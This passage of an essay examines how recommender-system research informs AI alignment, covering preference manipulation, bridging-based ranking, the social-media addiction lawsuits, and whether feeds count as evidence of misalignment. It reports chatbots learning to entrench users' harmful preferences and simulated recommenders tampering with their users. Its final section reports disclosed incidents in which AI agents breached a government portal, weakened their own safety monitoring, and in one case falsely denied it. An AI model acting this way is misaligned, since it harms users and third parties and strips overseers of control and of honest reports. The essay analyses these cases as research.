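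Human factors are the exception. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of what can go wrong when developers train an AI system on people's judgments, cites the 2022 paper on preference shifts in feeds. Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked on both papers, and Krueger also contributed to the survey.

### From feeds to manipulation by chatbots

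Carroll's work is the clearest example of ideas passing from recommender research into alignment research. His publication list begins in 2019 with research on how AI systems can coordinate with people. He presented early versions of the preference-shift paper at a recommender conference in 2021. In 2023 he worked on the Twitter audit and, with Krueger and others, on *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, which applies the same account of manipulation to recommenders and language models.

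In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues described both kinds of system with the same mathematics. An RL recommender optimises real-time reward, while a system trained on a reward model learned beforehand may optimise initial reward. They imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a man called Charlie. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought at first, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They call this "reward lock-in".

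Later that year, Williams, Carroll and others trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings. They cite the 2024 paper on changing preferences when introducing the problem. In their review of earlier research, they add the work on hidden incentives, preference shifts and user tampering, and write that studies of recommenders had already demonstrated such incentives. They also point out that recommender companies already train their systems the same way, by releasing them, collecting reactions and retraining, and for similar commercial reasons. Some of them also worked on the earlier recommender research, and they come close to saying that their paper builds on it.

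Alignment research adopted the diagnosis from recommender research more than the remedies. Williams and colleagues doubt that either the 2022 penalty or path-specific objectives would be enough without unrealistic assumptions, and they tested filters and extra safety training instead. They also drew on general theory about systems that tamper with feedback, in addition to research on feeds.

Micah Carroll now works on OpenAI's safety team, on deception and on ways to oversee and monitor AI systems, according to his MATS page. He could bring the analysis of feeds to a company that has trained a chatbot on users' ratings, but his job there is not evidence that this analysis has changed how OpenAI trains its models.

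### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking promotes items that win approval from people who usually disagree. *Bridging Systems* (2023), by Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, defines the idea not only for recommenders but also for online collective dialogues and deliberations led by a human facilitator.

The best-known example is Community Notes, in which volunteers on X write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula that predicts each rating:

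rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ·*f*ₙ

Here μ is raters' overall tendency to call notes helpful, *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is, and *f*ᵤ·*f*ₙ is how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that μ and *i*ᵤ are 0 and that raters' viewpoints *f*ᵤ are either +1 or −1. A partisan note with *i*ₙ = 0.1 and *f*ₙ = 0.8 gets a rating of 0.9 from the +1 side and −0.7 from the −1 side. A neutral note with *i*ₙ = 0.5 and *f*ₙ = 0.1 gets 0.6 and 0.4. If nine-tenths of the raters are on the +1 side, the partisan note has the higher average rating, 0.74 against 0.58, but the neutral note still has the higher helpfulness score, 0.5 against 0.1.

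Li and colleagues propose training language models to write Community Notes that earn a high score. A reward model would predict how various kinds of people would rate a note, and the bridging formula would turn those predictions into a reward. They describe this as adapting training from human feedback, and three of them work on Community Notes. It is only a proposal, and they warn that such a model could learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, or bland ones that offend nobody. They also suggest helping raters by having AI systems argue for and against each note, an idea they take from AI safety research.

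Some projects that ask the public how AI should behave have also used bridging. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. One team, in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), used bridging-based ranking to find points of agreement, and Ovadya advised on the process. He and Thorburn later wrote *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024) with Smitha Milli, who led the Twitter audit, and others. It sets out a framework for judging how democratically AI organisations make decisions.

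The method Anthropic used resembles bridging but has a different origin. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 American adults used Polis, the website that maps agreement in large groups, to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. Software sorted the participants into two groups by opinion. The team then scored each principle by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that did.

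Suppose two-thirds of participants are in one group. A statement supported by 90% of that group and 30% of the other has 70% support overall but scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A statement supported by 60% of each group has only 60% support overall but scores higher, at 0.36. The team took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. The model trained on these principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own list, and did equally well on language and mathematics tests.

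Huang and colleagues took the scoring rule from a paper on Polis, and their review of earlier work doesn't mention feed ranking. *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems* (2023) describes Polis and bridging-based ranking as related, but dates the Polis paper to 2021, a year before the bridging paper. Two of Huang's Anthropic co-authors, Deep Ganguli and Esin Durmus, had written about Polis in 2023 with Vendrov, who co-wrote the 2019 proposal, but this doesn't connect them to any method from feeds.

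*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring rule partly addresses this, because a statement could reach 0.723 only if at least 72.3% of each group agreed with it. But it doesn't protect people who are a minority within their own group.

### What alignment research used little

The evidence on long-run outcomes has had little effect on how developers train chatbots. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, by Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026), compares the two fields directly. The paper uses "myopia" to mean relying on signals of immediate satisfaction, which is broader than training a learner to count only immediate reward.

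In their account, recommender companies found that clicks and likes often diverged from users' longer-term interests, so they began to optimise for long-term value. But they mostly measured that value by whether people kept using the product, and optimising for continued use can make problems such as addiction worse. Chatbot developers still depend heavily on judgments of single responses. Written principles make them less dependent on ratings, but developers generally apply the principles to one response at a time too.

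Denton and colleagues add that studies of long-term effects usually come after developers have built a model and rarely influence its training. They cite a year-long study in which AI at first made cancer specialists more productive but gradually eroded their expertise. A rating in the first week would have recorded only the benefit. Denton and colleagues argue from published research and did not survey companies' practices, so "rarely" is their judgment, though they work at a major developer.

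Platforms' experience shows why long-run measures matter and why they are hard to use. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook test that stopped using some measures of quality in certain users' rankings. Those users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. Broad outcomes such as wellbeing are harder to use, because changes to ranking typically move them by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. A chatbot developer who copied the platforms would therefore have had a reasonable way to measure retention but not wellbeing.

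The lessons that Denton and colleagues draw from recommenders also leave out a system's incentive to change its users. They recommend training that takes account of effects over months and years, but such training could create that incentive.

Developers have taken up public participation only in part. The volunteer food-delivery service that Stray and his co-authors admired had involved each group that its decisions affected. In Anthropic's project, Huang and colleagues instead consulted a cross-section of Americans and screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, though chatbots might affect those people too.

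Alignment research has also neglected the finding that few people adjust their settings. At most platforms in the workshop, only a few percent of users touched any ranking control other than following accounts. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% turned the option on, but 35% left it on when Meta made hiding the default. Vendrov and Nixon wrote in 2019 that almost nobody used Facebook's options for customising the feed. The same problem affects any plan to align chatbots by letting each user state what they want, because most people will keep the developer's default.

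### What recommender researchers took from alignment

Academic researchers who study recommenders adopted the analysis of incentives. In his thesis, Sparr built on the work on preference shifts. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), a mathematical study of how recommendations change preferences, discusses the 2022 method as one of two main approaches.

There is less sign of it in companies. At the workshop, participants described ranking formulas that predict clicks, launch decisions based on one or two weeks of data, and team goals measured over six to twelve months. These nested rounds of selection resemble the outer loop that revealed a hidden incentive in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. The workshop paper doesn't discuss whether such selection rewards changing users, even though two of its authors, Stray and Milli, had worked closely with safety researchers. The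 omission is weak evidence about what companies do in private, since the workshop was about which signals to use in ranking.

Engineers have made more use of language models themselves. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a recommender that people can steer in words, much as Vendrov and Nixon had imagined. A user might ask for posts that are funny but not mean, or for no political content after 8 p.m. The system adds one term to the usual ranking formula:

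Score = engagement score + *w* × predicted satisfaction with the item, given the request

The weight *w* sets how much the request counts relative to past behaviour. A language model judges a sample of items in advance, and smaller models learn to imitate its judgments, because asking the language model to judge every item would be far too slow on a platform with billions of them. The smaller models turn each item into a list of numbers ahead of time, so a new request needs only one pass through a model and a quick multiplication. In a test on films, a request for "movies with a green ogre" returned two *Shrek* films, then *Kung Fu Panda*.

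Nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd felt more in control and more satisfied with this system than with ordinary filters. Their engagement did not fall, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest loss. The study also can't show whether people would use the feature unprompted, because the team recruited these users to try it. Participants in the 2024 workshop had hoped that more people would use controls if they could write what they wanted, but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write a sentence. The system also optimises a new proxy, a language model's prediction of what would satisfy the user.

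Carroll and Dragan, who worked on both this system and the 2022 penalty, moved from feeds to chatbots and then used language models to improve feeds.

### Why some ideas travelled and others didn't

The arrival of capable language models is the best-supported explanation for what happened to two of the sub-problems. Once chatbots could follow written principles and ask people what they meant, developers could work on both sub-problems without a recommender feed. Carroll and Vendrov both moved towards language models, which fits this explanation. It doesn't explain what happened to learning from scarce feedback, because the main method for that dates from 2017, before those models arrived.

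Limited access to data also held the work back. Vendrov and Nixon had promised quick tests on deployed feeds, but companies keep almost all popular recommenders secret, partly to stop people gaming them. The CTRL-Rec team turned to films because social media, news and shopping sites generally lacked suitable public data. Milli worked at Meta, but the company only advised on the research. Community Notes publishes its notes and ratings, and its scoring method inspired a proposal for training language models, but this is only one case, and insiders helped to write the proposal. Alignment researchers also made little use of findings that platforms had allowed the workshop to publish, which secrecy can't explain.

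Long-run measures have probably been neglected partly because of commercial incentives. Williams and colleagues point out that users' ratings are free to developers and that training on them can increase use of the product. Long-run effects also take time to measure, and it is hard to tell which of a model's behaviours caused a change in someone's life. But nobody has tested the commercial explanation, and the two-year Facebook result suggests that a company can also lose business by relying on short tests.

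Researchers may also have meant different things by alignment. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish making AI do its task reliably, making it good for society and preventing it from taking over. They put the harms of recommenders under the second heading. Research on chatbots took up the incentive to influence people, which also matters for controlling advanced AI, but mostly not the findings about wellbeing and users' settings, which fits this distinction. Bridging fits less well, because it is meant to reduce social division, yet OpenAI funded a project that used it. The groups also overlapped, since Russell, Krueger, Hadfield-Menell and Carroll all worked on both feeds and the control of advanced AI.

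## Do deployed recommenders count as evidence that AI will be misaligned?

People who warn about advanced AI often cite social media feeds as an example of misalignment that already exists. An argument that advanced AI will be misaligned usually combines several claims, and feeds may be strong evidence for some of them and irrelevant to others. The table lists five of these claims.

| Claim about AI | What a recommender would have to show |
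|---|---|
| Proxy failure: a measure comes apart from the goal when a system optimises it hard | Engagement rises while the value to users or to others falls |
| Unrequested means: a system finds harmful ways to score that nobody asked for | A harmful strategy that raised the score and that no engineer had specified |
| Planning: a system works out such means in situations unlike its training | Recommendations that make sense only because of where they lead, in circumstances absent from the training data |
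| Resistance: a system acts to stop people correcting it | Behaviour that makes correction less likely and occurs for that reason |
| Neglect: owners know of a fault and leave it in place | Knowledge of a harm, an available fix and a decision not to use it |

If the claim about proxy failure is the only one that is true, AI systems may do a lot of harm, but their owners can retrain them. Forecasts in which people lose control of AI generally also assume that the systems plan and resist correction.

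### Why some people call feeds misaligned AI

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used feeds as his example of misalignment in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of 10 June 2025. Altman (2025) describes the aim of alignment as getting AI systems to pursue what people "collectively really want over the long-term". Feeds fail this test, he writes, because they serve short-term preferences extremely well by exploiting something in the brain that overrides long-term ones. The newsletter jasmi.news quotes a blunter tweet in which he called feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs".

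Of the problems on the list, Altman describes only proxy failure. He cites no evidence about the brain and mentions no feed that plans or resists. The more useful part of his comparison is about scale. Elsewhere in the post he observes that a small misalignment in ChatGPT could do a great deal of harm across hundreds of millions of users. A feed with that many users can do damage without any foresight if its measure of what people want is slightly wrong. Altman had recent experience of this, since OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering update to GPT-4o six weeks before the post.

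Stuart Russell claims that feeds change their users to make them more predictable. This would be stronger evidence of misalignment, because the system would be pursuing its objective in a way nobody asked for, but the experiments on real platforms don't establish that it happens.

The most developed version of the case comes from the computer scientist Kristina Lerman. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that recommenders do exactly what their designers trained them to do, which is to predict behaviour, and that predictable behaviour differs systematically from what people want or need. She traces the harm to three mechanisms:

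1. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent from person to person than considered judgments. A model trained on behaviour therefore learns the quick reactions best.
2. The feed's choices affect what people do, and what they do becomes its next training data, so small early differences can grow.
3. Across millions of people, these loops produce results that nobody chose, such as hostility between groups.

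Lerman also argues that better technology won't help, because more data about quick reactions is more of the wrong signal, and a system that predicts engagement perfectly may only widen the gap. If she is right, feeds are a warning about more capable AI, because a stronger optimiser with the same objective would do worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leads to the same conclusion.

One of her examples, however, supports the opposite conclusion. In the MusicLab experiment, participants rated songs by unknown artists on a site that ranked them by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but which ones did so differed between identical copies of the site, and a song's quality did not predict its success well. The site only sorted songs by download count and did not model its users. If a sorted list can fail in this way, the failure is evidence about crowds and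 popularity measures, and only weak evidence about what an intelligent system will do.

Lerman offers a framework and reports no new experiment. She acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes poor mental health, although reviews consistently find a correlation. She is more confident that feeds drive hostility between political groups. But when Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine-tenths of the most hostile posts from people's feeds, warmth towards the other party rose by only about two degrees on a 100-degree scale.

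### What feeds show about measures and means

Recommenders provide better evidence for proxy failure than for any other claim about the systems themselves. Twitter's algorithm selected political tweets that people said they did not want, and Facebook's attempt to reward meaningful interactions rewarded arguments. There is less evidence on whether the gap between the proxy and what people want grows as optimisation gets stronger, the question that matters most for advanced AI. The closest thing to a test is the Facebook experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which removing some measures of quality raised activity after a month and lowered it after two years. The experiment shows short-term and long-term measures diverging, but it doesn't track what happens to people's lives as a company optimises harder.

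Recommenders offer moderate support for the claim about unrequested means. Nobody at Facebook asked for insults, but a ranking formula that gave points for long comments promoted posts that attracted insults. In that sense the system arrived at a harmful way to score. However, people did much of the work. BuzzFeed's staff and a Polish party's social media team figured out what the formula rewarded, and they or others like them wrote it. The feed only chose among the posts they supplied. An AI agent that writes its own text and code could both supply the material and choose among it, so feeds probably understate how inventive such an agent would be, but they don't show that it would be inventive.

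User tampering would be a much clearer example, but so far it has appeared only in simulations whose designers made sure it would increase the recommender's reward.

### Does a recommender plan?

Rohin Shah's main objection to the comparison, in 2021, was that recommenders lack what makes alignment hard, because they don't act deliberately or make plans in situations they haven't seen before. He therefore expected little of what researchers learned from feeds to apply to alignment.

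Ivan Vendrov thought this was the real point of disagreement. He replied that a small but growing share of recommenders were trained with RL, and that these could certainly produce and carry out complex new sequences of actions to pursue an objective. He added that they constantly dealt with new situations because the world keeps changing, whereas most alignment researchers worked in toy environments that don't change.

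Shah asked how Vendrov knew this, since most of the RL systems Shah was aware of seemed to repeat what had worked well in the past. He acknowledged that the very largest might be exceptions, such as the game-playing systems AlphaZero (chess and Go), AlphaStar (*StarCraft II*) and OpenAI Five (*Dota 2*).

The two kinds of system would behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose a recommender has learned that people who watch cooking videos stay longer if it first shows them a few travel clips. Then a pandemic closes the borders, and travel clips make people miserable. A system that repeats what worked will keep showing the clips until enough people have left for the new data to outweigh the old. A system that plans, using some model of why the clips worked, could switch on the first day. Published accounts of RL recommenders at YouTube and Facebook report higher engagement, which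 either kind of system could achieve.

The simulated recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained fits Shah's description better than Vendrov's. It tested a user's politics, showed her items she disliked and then collected the extra clicks, which looks like a plan from outside. But the recommender was a table with a separate entry for each combination of items shown and items clicked. It could handle types of user absent from its training because their clicks led to entries that training had already filled in. In a situation that training had never reached, it would have had no filled-in entry to use.

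On the evidence so far, Shah was right about recommenders. His remark about RL in general now looks less accurate, because developers use RL to train agents that carry out long, unfamiliar tasks. A system can also be dangerous without planning. If it serves a billion people, repeating whatever has worked can spread a harmful habit very widely. But when a system has to stumble on a harm and repeat it, it leaves evidence, and its owners get many chances to notice. A planned harm could succeed the first time, and we can't judge from feeds how likely that is.

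Deployed recommenders also provide no evidence that AI will resist human intervention. A recommender's only actions are choices about what to show or send. When Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, the feed ranked posts by the new formula. The Chinese sleep reminders did backfire, but apparently because they gave the recommender new data about which users liked celebrities, not because it resisted them.

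### The feed that served its owner

A feed that keeps people scrolling may be doing what the company wants. In that case the conflict is between a firm and its customers, an old problem that casinos and tobacco companies had without any AI. Nobody describes a slot machine as misaligned with the casino. One of the first readers of Vendrov and Nixon's proposal made this objection in 2019, and it is probably the most serious objection to using feeds as a warning about AI that doesn't do what its makers intend.

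The Netflix engineer's comment on the same proposal extends this point. If subscriptions align a recommender with whatever people choose to pay for, then bad feeds can be fixed by changing the business model, and alignment research has little role in the solution.

Renewing a subscription does take more thought than watching another episode, and in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the thoughtful part of a person decides whether to come back at all. But renewals provide very little feedback. Someone who watches 30 programmes in a month and then renews has given the company a single response to 30 choices, weeks after most of them. A recommender choosing what to show tonight still needs a faster measure, such as what people finish watching. Subscriptions may therefore reduce the conflict between company and customer, but the recommender still relies on a proxy. Comparing similar recommenders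 at companies funded by subscriptions and by advertising would help to separate the effects of the business model from those of the proxy. If the same faults appeared at both, the business model could not be the whole explanation.

Feeds have also worked against the interests of the companies that run them, which is misalignment in the sense that safety researchers usually mean. YouTube's watch time rose by 0.5% when the company demoted tabloid-style videos, and Facebook lost activity in the long run when it ignored quality. These failures are real but small, so they give little reason to fear a superintelligence.

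So the objection is partly right. Where a feed harmed its users and enriched its owner, the harm may be evidence about what engineers will want AI to do, but it isn't evidence that they will be unable to make AI do it.

### What the trials brought out

Lawsuits over addictive design have tested some of this. Thousands of them accuse Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, of knowingly seeking to addict children, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The companies deny it and say they have taken steps to make their apps safe.

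The first case to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman, known as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury found negligence by Meta and YouTube to be a substantial factor in causing her harm. In New Mexico, a jury and then a judge found against Meta. A federal trial in Oakland began on 18 August and ended in its second week, when Meta settled with nearly every state.

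| Case (2026) | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, March | Negligence by Meta and YouTube | $6 million, half of it punitive; both companies are appealing |
| New Mexico jury, March | 75,000 breaches of consumer law | $375 million, at $5,000 each |
| New Mexico judge, August | Meta created a public nuisance | $567 million; Meta said it would appeal |
| Oakland, August | None, because the parties settled | $12.2 billion to $17.1 billion, subject to court approval |

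A second trial in Los Angeles ended without a jury verdict. Meta settled with both plaintiffs, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap did the same during jury selection.

These cases provide less evidence about recommendation algorithms than their size suggests, because American law gave the plaintiffs reason to focus on other parts of the products. Section 230 of a 1996 statute protects platforms from liability for what their users post. According to a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice, the state therefore chose to sue Meta over the design of its products rather than as a publisher. Kaley's lawyers also focused on features such as autoplay. Engineers built autoplay and endless scrolling on purpose, and neither involves any learning, so a finding that they harm children is not evidence about what an algorithm discovered on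 its own.

The New Mexico judge found that Meta had intentionally used features including recommendations, endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, according to *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (Volack and Zahn, 2026). But he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech as reasons he could not order changes to the algorithm (KANW, 2026).

The more convincingly the states prove that Meta acted "intentionally", the weaker its feed becomes as an example of AI that its owner failed to control. Linda Singer, a lawyer for New Mexico, told the jury that the algorithm's output was "meant to be engagement and time spent". Kevin Huff, for Meta, replied that the company invests in safety partly because it is "good for business", according to WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026). If Singer is right, the feed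 did what Meta wanted, and the case is about a company's choices. If Huff is right and the feed harmed children anyway, it damaged something Meta wanted to protect, which is closer to an alignment failure.

### Faults that owners knew about

Proof of intent or knowledge does support the claim about neglect, and the trials added a good deal of it. The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) quotes internal messages from the plaintiffs' filings. In one, a Meta researcher called Instagram "a drug" and wrote that "top down directives" drove everything towards making people come back. The filings also allege that Meta's own research found "mild" problematic use among 55% of Facebook's users and "severe" problems among 3.1%, but that the company published only the 3.1% figure, as an upper bound. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly said that 3% of billions is still millions of people. For two billion users,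 3.1% would be 62 million.

Other documents suggest that the company avoided finding out more. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta turned down internal proposals to study its effect on teenagers' health, and set a goal of getting academics to disavow Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to worsening mental health. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, faced questions in Oakland about employees who had limited his exposure to data on teenagers' safety, and said this was news to him (Bell, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*, 2026). If staff did keep such data from him, a company can neglect a fault without the person in charge deciding to.

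Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose the messages, and a company with tens of thousands of employees will have some who say alarming things whether or not they are right. YouTube called one of the slides about its conduct "cherry-picked". The settlement doesn't prove the allegations either, because a company that faces dozens of trials may pay to end them. Shah had made a similar point about Tristan Harris, who treated companies' changes to their products as proof that critics had been right. Shah thought the changes were equally consistent with companies responding to public outcry, however serious the problem was.

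The terms of the settlement are more informative because they suggest why faults persist. People under 18 get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026), if TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept comparable terms, the limit falls to one hour on each platform, the overnight block grows from six hours to nine, and Meta may pay up to $4.9 billion more. Meta will apparently accept tighter limits if its rivals can't pick up the teenagers it turns away. The clause could also be a product of hard bargaining, but it fits the theory that competition stops a company from fixing a known fault alone.

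Most of the remedies restrict the feed without changing its objective. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists time limits, a ban on showing like counts to teenagers and an option to switch to a feed without personalisation. That option probably won't change much, because few people use the controls they already have. The New Mexico judge ordered a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* notes that his measures apply only in that state and have no deadline.

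Companies have also fixed many faults without a court order. For example, YouTube demoted borderline videos, and Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions. The fixes that stalled were mostly those that risked lowering the measure managers cared about, such as the wider change to Facebook's reshare credit. Whether companies fix a fault therefore seems to depend on how much the fix would lower that measure.

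This evidence about neglect carries over to AI better than anything else in the history of feeds, because it concerns how companies behave rather than a particular kind of software. Meta, for example, builds both feeds and chatbots. But the harm from a feed fell mostly on its users and the public, while the profits went to its owner. An AI system that deceived its developers or escaped their control would harm its owner too, so the owner would have a stronger reason to fix it. The evidence therefore applies best to AI that makes money for its owner while harming other people.

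### How much should a piece of evidence count?

Arguments about feeds usually list evidence without saying how far it ought to change anyone's mind. Bayes' rule supplies a way to do so. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by a ratio:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that a large platform's recommender has learned to change its users' politics because the changed users click more. The figures below are invented.

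| Evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisation has risen | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 12% |
| A direct experiment finds the effect | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |
| A direct experiment finds nothing | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 5% |

Rising polarisation is very weak evidence that AI will be misaligned, because polarisation was likely to rise anyway. In the United States, the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties has been growing for about four decades, since before social media feeds existed. Shah found algorithms a less convincing explanation than the number of people whose behaviour can now be shared. People used to see the worst behaviour from among thousands of opponents, and now they see the worst from among hundreds of millions, so the other side looks worse even if it hasn't changed. That would happen on any large network where people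 record and share what they see, with or without a ranking algorithm.

In the direct experiment described earlier, a platform trains copies of its recommender that differ in whether changing people can increase their reward. This experiment deserves a much higher ratio because it removes most other explanations, such as national politics, video makers and the general unpleasantness of the internet, which affect all the copies alike. The ratio is no higher than 6 because one copy depends on a learned model of users, and errors in that model could create a false difference or hide a real one.

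Weak evidence can add up if the observations are independent. Ten independent observations with a ratio of 1.2 would together have a ratio of about 6.2, slightly more than the experiment. But the observations people usually offer aren't independent. Angrier politics, less trust in news and more hostility between parties are largely the same trend described three times, so counting them separately would be a mistake.

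The same reasoning applies to expert opinion. Shah was reluctant to defer to people who had studied recommenders because, as far as he could tell, they had taken up the subject after hearing the weak arguments, so they would probably think there was a problem whether or not there was one. He thought the question was worth investigating and did not claim to know that there was no problem. He objected mainly to how sure people were.

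A positive result would also have a limited effect on beliefs about advanced AI. The simulations had already established that an ordinary learning algorithm will exploit its influence over people if doing so reliably increases its reward. Nobody knows whether this happens to increase reward on a real platform, or whether a recommender there can learn that it does. An experiment on Facebook or YouTube would answer those questions, so we would learn more about Facebook or YouTube than about AI in general. The result would barely change beliefs about planning and resistance.

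### Recommenders and AI agents

Researchers no longer need recommenders as an analogy for studying planning and resistance in AI. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's October report *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, an agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' October report *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

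No recommender has a comparable record. Weakening a monitor is a harmful step that nobody requested, and it makes correction harder, so these cases bear directly on two claims for which feeds offer moderate evidence or none. They don't settle either claim, because the agents' reasons are unclear. OpenAI suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent in their tasks, and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. An agent that switches off a monitor to speed up a job has used a means nobody requested, but it hasn't resisted correction unless it also meant to avoid being corrected. OpenAI also chose which cases to publish, and it is hard to estimate how often agents misbehave from 19 cases without knowing how many tasks went normally.

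Still, apparent misalignment in an agent is better evidence about agents than misalignment in a recommender, even if it is harder to interpret. In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon proposed testing alignment methods on recommenders, partly because there was no AGI to test them on. Researchers can now test these methods on agents that plan, write code and talk to the people who supervise them, so recommenders have lost most of their value as a substitute for such systems.

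Deployed recommenders are still useful for studying how a system's owners behave over many years. OpenAI's cases are recent and known mostly from the company's own account, whereas the lawsuits have produced a decade of Meta's internal messages and testimony from its executives. There are already signs that similar questions will arise about AI. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the breach of the Medicare portal happened in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September.

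Recommenders are also the best available case for studying slow effects on people. Engineers can use a log to find when a breach happened and who caused it. They had no such event or culprit to find in the Facebook test that looked good after a month and bad after two years. The experiments on political attitudes needed thousands of participants to detect shifts of a degree or two. A personal agent that reads someone's email, does their shopping and gradually changes what they want could have similar effects. A list of incidents would miss them, because the agent would not have done anything on any one day that an engineer would think to report.
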